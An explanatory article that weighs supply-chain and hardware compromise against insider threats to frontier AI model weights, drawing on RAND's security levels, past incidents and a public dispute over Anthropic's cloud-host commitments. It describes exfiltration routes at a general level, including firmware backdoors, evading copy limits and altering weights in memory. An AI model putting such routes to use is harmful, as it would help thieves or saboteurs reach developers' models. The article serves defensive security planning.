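# Supply-chain and hardware compromise versus insiders as threats to AI model weights

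## How model weights can be stolen through staff and through suppliers

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network, which is a very large number of simple computing units joined together. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), the weights attached to those units determine how the network processes its input. The weights are stored as files. Security specialists call copying them out of the systems meant to hold them exfiltration, and anyone who does it can run the model without its owner's limits.

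Developers of frontier models, the most capable models, guard their weights, but many people have to work near them. Some are employees, and others work for suppliers that sell the developers chips, write software they depend on, or rent them datacenter space. Someone could steal the weights through either group, and specialists disagree about which one developers should worry about more.

### What one copy is worth

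The usual reference on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by RAND, an American non-profit research organization. It singles out the weights largely because training a model costs far more than running one. Training GPT-4 took thousands of years of processor time and reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Estimates at the time put the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan on which the network is built, but this is much less of a secret, because many employees know it and the structure of the weights may reveal it.

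Once stolen model weights are on someone else's disk, the company can't revoke them as it could a stolen password. RAND knows of at least one leading model that leaked irretrievably, and arguably a second. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

Frontier weights already ran to terabytes in 2024, so copying them takes time and produces traffic that a security team can notice. But a thief may not need the full file. A compressed version that keeps only 4 bits of each weight still performs decently, and in models built from many partly separate "experts", even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. RAND advises defenders to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the full file.

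RAND's companion study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that an employee can give away an important research technique in a short conversation. To steal a terabyte of weights, however, a thief has to reach a machine that holds them, which is why the people who make and look after those machines matter so much to weight security.

### From chip delivery to public service

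RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use, public service over the internet, and on-premises deployment, where another organization runs the model on its own machines. The following example traces one model through these settings for a developer that rents its computers.

Servers can be compromised before they hold any model weights. The chip designer, the server manufacturer, the firmware developers (firmware is software built into a device that runs beneath the operating system) and the people who ship and install the equipment all have a chance to tamper with it. If one of them plants something, it can stay there until the model exists. The building that houses the servers has its own technicians, guards, cleaners and air-conditioning contractors. RAND points out that a service worker can pose a threat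 without any connection to the sensitive system, as long as they have access to the right room.

AI developers install software written mostly by other people. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, and CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its processors, depend on long chains of other components. RAND thinks such platforms are unlikely to be secure.

Model weights can be stolen once training begins. During training they are in the processors' memory, and the engineers who run the job save interim copies, called checkpoints, which may stay on a server after they are forgotten. Researchers who adjust the finished model or study its inner workings often use tools that give them the full weights. Other employees may have access for reasons that have little to do with research. RAND's interviewees described "break glass" privileges that can give people in operations or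 the legal department access to every relevant encryption key for emergencies or legal compliance.

To run the public service, the developer loads copies of the weights onto inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, in many datacenters. Customers send and receive text but never handle the files, although in theory someone could reconstruct part of a model from enough answers. The staff of each datacenter are physically close to a working copy, as are the customer's own administrators in an on-premises deployment. Outsiders thus have most of their opportunities before training and after release, while the developer's own people have the freest access in between.

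An insider, in the narrow sense, is an employee or contractor of the AI developer. RAND uses the term similarly, giving a company employee as its example of an insider threat. A supplier is an outside organization that provides the developer with hardware, software or services, and a supplier compromise is an attack that reaches the developer through a supplier. A cloud host is a supplier, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose datacenters run another developer's model.

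People disagree about whether a data center host's staff count as insiders. Like an employee, a technician who services the racks has a valid badge and a legitimate reason to be there, but the developer did not hire them and cannot dismiss them. On RAND's list, theft by the technician would fall under vendors or physical access.

### The routes on RAND's list

RAND lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Its researchers drew on published material and interviews with 32 experts (the conclusion says 31). Fourteen of the 32 worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts. Two specialized in insider threats, and the breakdown of experts has no separate group for hardware or supply chains. The researchers included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it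 new but likely, or if several experts told them of cases that had never become public.

Three of the 38 routes make up the supply-chain category. The first, "services and equipment the organization uses", includes processors, firmware, operating systems, chat programs, printers and the wiring in the walls. The second, "code and infrastructure incorporated into the codebase", means other people's software that the developer builds into its own, much of it open source and some of it maintained by volunteers. The third is vendors with access to information, such as a code-hosting site or a consultant who configures servers. An attacker who uses this route may never enter the developer's network, because the vendor already holds the data or the credentials.

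The human-intelligence category has five routes:

- **Bribes and cooperation.** The attacker pays or persuades an employee, or finds one who already has a grievance. The employee need not know who is asking, or even that anything is wrong: RAND's example is a payment to try out a new demonstration product.
- **Extortion.** Threats may concern the employee or the employee's family. Sometimes the attacker first obtains a small improper favor and then threatens to expose it.
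- **Candidate placement.** A state trains someone to be an attractive applicant and waits for the developer to hire them. Since many employers look for the same qualities, an agent prepared for one target can serve for another.
- **Organizational leverage.** An investor or donor gains a hold over the company, then uses it to press for access.
- **Organizationally approved access.** Some or all of the company's leaders knowingly let the outsider in, often for money and in secret.

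Bribery, extortion and candidate placement work through individual staff, who may be disloyal, frightened or deceived, while organizational leverage works on the whole company, which may not realize that anything is wrong. RAND describes an investor who promotes a partnership that leads the developer to adopt the partner's software. Once the developer has adopted it, the attack is hard to tell from a supplier compromise.

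The category names can also mislead. Physical access is a separate category with seven routes, from walking into a server room to military seizure, though an employee or a contractor could let an attacker in. Deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain, including processors and AI software, is listed among the AI-specific attacks. The three supply-chain entries and five human ones therefore omit relevant routes, so comparing their numbers doesn't establish that people are the larger problem.

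### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the resources available to an operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs to withstand attackers of that class.

| Attacker class | Resources, at the upper end | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited training, several days, $1,000 | SL1 |
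| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money and skill but real access | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people from varied professions, a year, $10 million, state resources | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years of work, $1 billion, infrastructure built up over decades | SL5 |

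RAND's third class also includes industrial spies and well-funded terrorist groups, and it admits the class is mixed. RAND put insiders there because stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a crime syndicate, though the measures only partly overlap.

The experts then helped to score each route for each class. A score of 1 stands for a chance of success of up to 20 percent, each further point adds another 20, and 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND gives these figures for the routes that matter most here:

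| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Code built into the codebase | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Machine-learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extorting staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
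| Leverage over the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access approved by company leaders | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Direct physical access | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

In these scores, "success" means that a single operation makes some useful progress toward the weights, not that it obtains them. The scores assume an average technology company with only the most basic protection, and the most capable attacker in each class. For a crime syndicate, tampered equipment and a bribed employee score the same. For an ordinary state operation, tampered equipment scores one point higher, but that difference is too small to support a ranking because RAND reports that answers on both the supply-chain and human-intelligence routes varied widely.

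### What each security level asks for

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also meets every requirement of SL1 and SL2. RAND offers them as a guide for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

Supply-chain measures begin at SL1, where the developer checks the reputation of important software before adopting it. At SL2, the developer's security team reviews every new vendor and supplier. Neither level's threat model includes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

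RAND's controls on staff begin at security level 3 (SL3). Every employee undergoes a background check, and those with access to the weights face extensive screening every six months. No more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Some experts thought a system could not be secure unless the number of people with any access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. To address this disagreement, RAND suggests letting researchers work on the weights through interfaces that make copying slow. One suggested design releases 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. Copying a tenth of the file, if that were enough for a thief, would still take about 28 years.

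SL3 also tightens the rules for suppliers. Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must match the developer's security. No outside service may access the weights, and hardware must come from reputable makers that have not been accused of espionage.

At SL4, where the opponent is a state agency, the developer stops relying on general-purpose hardware at security-critical points. Specialized chips that cannot run arbitrary programs handle connections between the protected machines and the outside world. RAND also calls for an audit of the source code behind all hardware on the developer's devices, and identifies network cards and GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, as a particularly large gap. SL4 also introduces confidential computing, which processes data in a hardware-protected area.

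SL5 restricts which hardware providers a developer can use. The developer must either make the equipment itself or buy equipment that a highly reliable source has vetted and continues to vet, for instance from a short list drawn up by the national security community. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable.

This order does not rank the dangers. RAND treats an insider as a type of attacker, in its third class, whereas a supplier is a route that several classes can use. RAND generally introduces a defense at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the relevant route. Attackers first score above 1 at OC2 for tampered equipment and code, and at OC3 for bribery. The scheme for research know-how by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adds both insider-risk controls and supply-chain assurance at its third level.

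Work since then has concentrated on Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first revision of a standard for AI datacenters meant to withstand top-priority state operations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group developing a standard and a technical roadmap that treat insider security and supply-chain security as separate strands. The group has more than 50 participants, including datacenter operators and chip providers.

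## Whether compromised suppliers or disloyal staff are the greater danger

A developer has to decide whether to spend its security money first on threats from its staff or from its suppliers. Screening, access limits and monitoring guard against disloyal staff. Guarding against compromised suppliers takes measures such as auditing source code, testing equipment and sometimes giving up a convenient product. There are good arguments for putting either first, and they depend partly on who the attacker is.

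### The case for putting suppliers first

Most of a developer's controls on people apply only to its own employees. It can screen an employee, log every file they open and require a colleague to approve what they do, but it can do none of this to an engineer at the company that writes its servers' firmware. It can demand good security in the contract, but the supplier has its own suppliers, and the developer may never know who they are. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses. According to RAND, the group got in through an outside vendor with access to Okta's systems, and the breach gave it a way into 366 companies.

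Such attacks can also take little effort per victim, because a backdoor (a hidden way in) in a common product can get an attacker into every company that uses it, while bribing an employee gets them into only one. AI developers share many products, including Ray, a framework for running AI work across many machines, which many leading AI companies use. RAND reports that flaws in Ray let attackers compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

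Ordinary security software runs on a server's operating system, and firmware runs beneath it. Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. In a test, security researchers at Nvidia took over one of these controllers and used its remote keyboard and screen to change how the server started up. This gave them a command line on the main operating system without a user's password. Secure Boot, which checks start-up software, was switched off on the server, but the researchers point out that an attacker could have switched it off through the controller unless a password protected the firmware settings. The flaws they used were reachable only after logging in to the controller, so a real attacker would first need a way past that login.

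The security company Eclypsium argues in *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* that an attacker could remotely plant a lasting backdoor in the controller of Nvidia's DGX servers and then control all the software on them, including language models. Eclypsium sells a product that checks for this kind of tampering.

Osborne reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* (2026) that counterfeit chips are slipping into global distribution channels. A bad component can stay in place for a long time. A flaw in the remote-management feature of Intel's chips lasted seven years before Intel patched it in 2017. A developer can cancel a distrusted employee's badge the same afternoon, but it may have to keep using processors it distrusts while it looks for replacements, since few companies make processors powerful enough for frontier models.

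### What a limit on copying can stop

RAND's proposal to slow down copying shows how the two threats differ. At 400 kilobytes an hour, the interface that researchers use returns about 3.5 gigabytes of results a year, or 0.35 percent of a one-terabyte model. If the model uses 16 bits for each weight and a thief can make do with 4, a usable copy takes up only 250 gigabytes, and a year's output is 1.4 percent of that.

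RAND also suggests a looser version that lets each approved researcher take out up to 1 gigabyte a month and gives this allowance to no more than about 50 accounts. At SL4, RAND would limit every connection out of the protected area, for example to a total of 5 percent of the model's size per year. The figures below follow from these numbers.

| Limit | Output in a year | Share of a 1 TB model | Time to copy a 250 GB version |
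|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 71 years |
| 1 GB a month, one researcher | 12 GB | 1.2% | 21 years |
| 1 GB a month, all 50 accounts | 600 GB | 60% | 5 months |
| 5% of the model a year, all connections | 50 GB | 5% | 5 years |

A single dishonest researcher could not steal the weights under any of these limits. The monthly allowance looks much less safe if an attacker hijacks all 50 accounts, so a developer would also need to cap the total across accounts.

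Someone who controls the machine beneath the interface can read the weights from memory and send them out over another connection, and the software that counts the researchers' output will register nothing unusual. This is why RAND wants the SL4 limit built into the hardware, for instance through cables that can carry only a little data. The server's firmware can't make such a cable faster. The attacker would then also have to compromise or bypass the network equipment, but the developer bought that from a supplier too.

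RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and hardly disruptive to legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm that work and still fail.

### The case for putting insiders first

An employee who works with the weights already has much of what an outside attacker needs. They may know which server still holds an old checkpoint, which tools give full access and which alarms the security team tends to ignore. An attacker who has compromised a server's firmware has to learn this remotely and then move a very large file without anyone noticing.

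Tampering with hardware is also difficult. An implanted chip has to fit the circuit board, pass the manufacturer's tests and have a way to communicate, and the board has to reach the right customer. Few organizations can manage all this, and those that can may find it easier to bribe an insider.

This argument is much weaker for software, where some attacks don't require a state's resources. In 2018 someone slipped code that stole cryptocurrency into a component of event-stream, a widely used JavaScript package. It went unnoticed for nearly two months and was part of 8 million downloads. In 2024, PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, briefly stopped accepting new accounts and projects because of a flood of malicious uploads.

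RAND's interviewees generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk across many kinds of attack and deserve significant effort, but they did not agree that insiders matter more than suppliers. Their estimates varied widely for both the human-intelligence and supply-chain routes. RAND also notes that a large part of insider risk comes from people who mean no harm but make mistakes or have poor security habits.

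A better reason to start with insiders is that developers have some chance of catching them. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information out of their organizations. In almost 40 percent of the cases, other people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. A developer can train its staff to report such signs, but it has no comparable source of warnings about a compromised circuit board.

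### What past attacks show

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to governments. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought the company, which gave them access to classified information from dozens of countries over several decades. They didn't need a traitor in any of those governments, so better staff vetting there would not have stopped them. But the operation required two intelligence services to buy a whole company, which is far beyond what a criminal group could do.

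The SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, reached more victims in much less time. Attackers linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service put a backdoor into updates of the company's network-management software, and about 18,000 organizations installed it. According to RAND, the attack affected the Pentagon as well as Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, on which many AI developers rely. This supports the claim that one product reaches many customers, although the attackers chose only around 200 of the organizations for closer attention. Such selectivity would offer little protection to a frontier developer, which would probably be near the top of any attacker's list.

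The xz backdoor of 2024 was a supplier compromise carried out by someone who had become a trusted maintainer. Xz is a small compression program that comes with most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending in helpful changes in late 2021, and during 2022 the volunteer who ran the project came to share control of it with him. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that could have let its owner into servers through SSH, the standard tool for remote login. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux. The discovery owed a lot to luck, which supports the view that a bad component is hard to detect. But Freund could inspect the open-source code once he was suspicious, and Linux distributors removed the backdoor quickly. Both would have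 been harder with closed firmware.

The evidence for hidden chips in commercial servers is much weaker. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* (2018) reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its story, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. RAND includes Chinese attacks on computer hardware among its examples but describes the access they gave as alleged. The case for ranking suppliers as the greater danger is therefore stronger if it relies on compromised software and firmware rather than hidden chips.

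In some operations, supplier compromise and insider access are hard to separate. Stuxnet was malware that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. RAND cites reports that the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic inside with a USB device, and that they attacked five vendors in preparation. The mechanic had a legitimate reason to be in the building, like an insider, but he got there through a front company. Vetting only the plant's own employees would have missed him, and checking only its equipment might have as well.

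### Incidents in 2026

In October 2026 Eclypsium published a demonstration, carried out with Nvidia, of how a model can be changed after developers have checked that its files are genuine and loaded its weights into the memory of a server or its GPUs. International Business Times, in *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), quotes the main point, that a component with enough privileges can make such changes. The easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers, according to Geller in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026). Attackers could also get in through firmware, memory controllers and management processors.

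In one example, the researchers altered the weights themselves. Such attacks result in faulty and dangerous answers to users, Lyngaas reports for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (2026). Garland writes for Eclypsium in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) that traditional security controls could also fail to detect this kind of compromise.

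The demonstration supports part of the argument that compromised suppliers are the greater danger. A component that can rewrite weights in memory can probably read them too, so a compromised driver or firmware chip could give a thief access to them. But the researchers changed a model's behavior and did not steal its weights. The attack also assumes control of a privileged component, and getting that control may be the hardest part. Eclypsium sells firmware security, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It also belongs to Nvidia's Inception program for start-ups, which Eclypsium says gives it access to Nvidia's technology and expertise.

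In another 2026 case, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had used third-party software to get into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours, and had reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or conversations, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk. The case shows that a supplier's software can let outsiders into a frontier developer's systems, but the business systems they entered were separate from the weights.

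In the clearest insider case of the same autumn, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9 on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and the accusation remains unproven. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign of access to model weights. Even if the accusation is true, a recording device could capture research secrets or passwords spoken in conversation, but not a terabyte of weights.

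The known leaks of weights, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, don't show which danger is greater either. Meta had given its language model to outside researchers who applied for access, and someone posted the files online within about a week. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had early access. In both cases the developer had given a copy to outsiders, so neither leak was a theft by the developer's own staff or through a compromised supplier.

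Incident counts can't show which threat is greater, because many of the most serious incidents stay secret. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The ranking probably depends on the attacker. For a criminal group or a competitor, a willing employee offers the most direct route to the weights, since a compromised software package provides only a starting point. A state has the resources to use both routes and can combine them, as the attackers did at Natanz. The ranking also changes as a developer improves its internal controls. Once only 20 people can copy the weights, and each copy needs several people's approval, suppliers become a more attractive target.

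### Buying hardware from trusted makers

Careful buying is a limited defense against compromised hardware because a supplier's good reputation doesn't prove that its products are safe. For much of its history, Crypto AG would probably have met RAND's SL3 requirement for reputable makers, and being based in neutral Switzerland was part of its appeal.

A US developer may be comfortable with the SL5 option of hardware vetted by the national security community, but a foreign developer might not be, because the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to other governments. Making the equipment in-house reduces dependence on outside companies, but the developer then has to employ and monitor chip designers and firmware engineers, which turns part of the supplier risk into insider risk. The developer would probably still need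 an outside factory to make the chips.

Because no maker is completely trustworthy, RAND also asks for several independent layers of defense: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. Two security programs on the same server don't meet this condition if both depend on the same compromised firmware. To get this independence, a developer may have to buy from different makers, which adds suppliers to vet but makes one bad product less likely to defeat every defense.

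### Whether AI changes the balance

AI models can now find software flaws quickly and cheaply. This most helps attackers who exploit accidental flaws in products, including the drivers and firmware that AI developers buy. In 2024, RAND noted that serious flaws in GPU drivers were already coming to light at a high rate. The ability to find flaws is less useful for recruiting a disloyal employee, although AI can also help attackers write convincing messages to staff.

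Defenders can use the same models, but they also have to fix the flaws they find. A developer can correct its own code immediately, but for firmware it has to wait for the supplier to write a patch and then take servers out of service to install it. Even ordinary software can stay vulnerable for years. Log4Shell, a flaw in a common Java logging tool, became public in 2021, and RAND reported in 2024 that 11 percent of Java codebases were still vulnerable to it.

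For now, the low cost of finding flaws probably favors attacks through suppliers. That could change if suppliers check their products with AI before shipping them. AI could also make the hardware source-code audits that RAND wants at SL4 much cheaper. Those audits would help against flawed firmware and backdoors hidden in code, but they could miss changes to a chip's circuits during manufacturing, which would not appear in the source code.

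## Whether cloud companies can be trusted to hold frontier weights

A developer probably has to trust its cloud host more than any other supplier. The host owns the servers, employs the technicians and decides who enters the building, so it doesn't need to plant anything in the hardware. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells access to them through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of Claude's weights run on all three companies' machines. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic had promised more protection against these hosts than it could deliver, and two Anthropic employees replied.

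### Habryka's argument

The promise in question is the ASL-3 Security Standard, part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level. Despite the similar name, it isn't RAND's SL3.) Anthropic began applying the standard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as it announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) goes through these steps:

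1. Anthropic undertook to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Its list of attackers included corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at cloud companies.
2. Claude's weights run in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft datacenters. Habryka inferred this from the regions where the hosts offered Claude. He thought these were ordinary commercial sites, where Anthropic probably had no cameras and no access logs that the host couldn't falsify.
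3. A senior executive at a host could order its own people to take the weights. They could walk up to a server, or divert a new copy of the model to a machine they had prepared, and adjust the logs.
4. With unlimited physical access, a competent team could probably extract the weights from a running machine. Habryka pointed to Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference, which describes protections that most datacenters lacked.
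5. Anthropic was therefore probably not keeping its promise.

Habryka didn't think Anthropic's use of these hosts was especially reckless. His complaint was that its written policy ruled out what it was doing.

Anthropic has since confirmed part of the second step. In its February 2026 risk report, it listed Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms among the places where it served Claude Opus 4.6. It listed only Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. This fits Habryka's description of ordinary datacenters, although Anthropic could have arranged extra protections there without disclosing them.

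### What Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, responded to the suggestion that the hosts' datacenters fell short of the standard. He wrote that Anthropic extended ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud partners. He could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that a May 2025 change to the policy addressed the concern.

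Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, relied on the same change to dispute the first step. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it announced the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic had removed "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers it promised to stop. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. The footnote defines a sophisticated insider as someone who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to "systems that process ...". Anthropic still promised robust controls against basic insiders, who have no persistent or time-limited access to those systems.

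If a host's executives count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic had made no promise about them. Habryka understood "insider" to mean Anthropic's employees or, at most, its contractors. Karnofsky cited a definition from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that also covers vendors and repair staff with regular access. He thought it natural to group a partner's authorized staff with employees, because both are hard to defend against for similar reasons and a company has its own motives for keeping the group small and vetted.

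Habryka estimated that the wider meaning would expand the group from perhaps 50 to 100 people to between 2,000 and 3,000. He also thought it had absurd results, since Anthropic could give unencrypted weights to a rival's chief executive and still claim to have kept its promise. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access, and expected Anthropic's own people to outnumber those who did.

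Habryka has the better case on the wording. Anthropic's list of attackers referred to "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the May 2025 change by saying that only a relatively small number of *employees* might be capable of stealing a model. That reason would be odd if the exclusion also covered staff at three of the world's largest companies. RAND's usage gives Karnofsky a little support. A participant in the discussion searched RAND's report and found one phrase, "e.g., company employees", that leaves room for other insiders, but almost every other passage mentioned only employees.

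Later in the exchange, Karnofsky narrowed the definition considerably. He said that by sophisticated insiders he had meant people authorized to access the weights themselves, and that he wasn't sure why the footnote referred to access to systems instead. A host's employees who could reach the machines but weren't authorized to access the weights were therefore still among the attackers Anthropic promised to stop. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

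The two men therefore disagreed mainly about the fourth step. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but said he wasn't confident. Habryka thought a mildly sophisticated team could do it. Amazon says its Nitro servers give no employee, however senior, a way to read customers' data. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design and found no gap in that claim. The review is good evidence about logins and administrative commands, but much weaker evidence about what a team could do with the server open on a workbench.

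### Whether a host would try

Karnofsky doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from partners. He also doubted that their executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable. Habryka agreed that a theft was unlikely. He put the chance that one of the three had a team capable of it at about 50 percent, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6 percent. He compared the likely scandal to the one Volkswagen faced for cheating on emissions tests.

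He also imagined circumstances in which a theft might be profitable. Suppose that 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, that stealing Claude's weights raises its chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points, and that Microsoft thinks it has a 10 percent chance of getting caught. The expected gain is then 3 percent of the company's value (0.3 × 0.1). The theft is profitable if exposure would cost less than 30 percent of that value, because a 10 percent chance of losing 30 percent is also an expected loss of 3 percent. Volkswagen's shares fell by about a third within days of the scandal in 2015, and if exposure caused a similar fall, Microsoft would roughly break even.

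The theft looks less attractive to the executive who would have to order it. Stealing trade secrets is a felony in the United States, and the shareholders would get most of the gain while the executive risked prison. The chance of discovery also seems higher than 10 percent. To profit from the weights, a host would have to let its researchers work with them, and any researcher who knew where they came from could report the theft.

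The year covered by Habryka's estimate ended in November 2026, and by early December no such attempt had become public. This is weak evidence about whether his estimate was right, because an event with a 6 percent chance usually doesn't happen and a successful theft might stay secret. Even if half of all attempts came to light within a year, the lack of reports would only lower the probability that one had taken place from 6 percent to about 3 percent.

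Hosts also have a lot to lose by stealing weights, because their cloud businesses depend on customers, including banks and governments, trusting the host not to look at their data. By the end of 2024 Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity. A host that stole Claude's weights would risk both its investment and one of its largest customers. It would also gain less from them than a criminal who can't get an account, because it can already use Claude legally.

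But all three hosts develop their own models, and a competitor can learn things from weights that it cannot learn from a model's answers. A host has less to gain from stealing weights if its contract already gives it rights to the models. Microsoft, for example, has little reason to steal OpenAI's weights, because an October 2025 agreement gave it rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

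### A host's employees and outside attackers

A host can also lose the weights against its will, to a technician acting alone or an outsider who breaks into its systems. The host then wants to stop the thief, and its guards, cameras and access logs also protect the developer. But if the host's leaders order the theft, they can switch those protections off.

| Who takes the weights | Does the host want to stop them? | Did ASL-3 cover them, on Karnofsky's account? |
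|---|---|---|
| The host's leaders | No | Out of scope at first; later in scope unless authorized to access the weights |
| A technician acting alone | Yes | Yes, unless authorized to access the weights |
| Criminals who break into the host | Yes | Yes |
| A state agency that targets the developer through the host | Yes | No |

Cloud companies have had disloyal employees. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying, over about a year, more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and datacenters to a personal account. Documents are far smaller than a frontier model's weights, so a theft of weights should be easier to notice. Vendors' staff are also a risk. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies obtained a key that let them use a restricted Anthropic model, though ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that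 they did not access its weights.

Outsiders have broken into hosts as well. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email, and a US government review board later called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Habryka suspected from Microsoft's reputation that adding it as a host had exposed Claude's weights to a wider range of attackers, but he said he wasn't confident of this. The break-in shows that a company with a very large security team can lose an important key, though a host can isolate model weights much more strictly than email.

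A developer's weights may still be safer from lone employees and ordinary criminals with a big cloud company than in the developer's own datacenter. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have spent many years defending datacenters. A developer that built one would have to hire its own guards and technicians, any of whom could turn out to be disloyal.

### What RAND asks of cloud storage

At SL3, RAND wants the developer to keep the weights on a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data and to give no third-party service access to them. RAND presumably doesn't count the cloud host as a third-party service, since it allows a cloud network and the host's machines have to use the weights to answer customers. Habryka's observation that Claude runs in commercial datacenters doesn't show that Anthropic falls short of SL3 on this point, because a host can set up a dedicated network inside an ordinary datacenter.

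SL4 is harder for hosts to meet, because RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't provide the isolation it requires. If so, a developer that sells its model through ordinary cloud platforms would need special facilities to reach SL4. Hosts can build separate sites, as Amazon has for its classified clouds, but everyone who uses Claude Gov needs at least a Secret clearance and has to work from an accredited network. Commercial customers would be unlikely to accept those conditions.

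RAND's classes of attacker don't fit a cloud host very well. A host's own espionage team might have no more people or money than the industrial spies in the third class, but it would already have access to the building. Protection that stops an outside company's spies could therefore fail against a host's team with the same budget.

### What developers now promise about hosts

Karnofsky led Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the company kept its commitment to ASL-3 security but moved SL4 into its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow unless others do.

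Karnofsky had told Habryka that he would push for clearer wording on the threats in dispute, but the February risk report did not provide it. Anthropic again said it protected the weights against corporate espionage but excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it again defined by their access to systems that process weights. A reader still can't tell whether that exclusion covers a Google datacenter manager.

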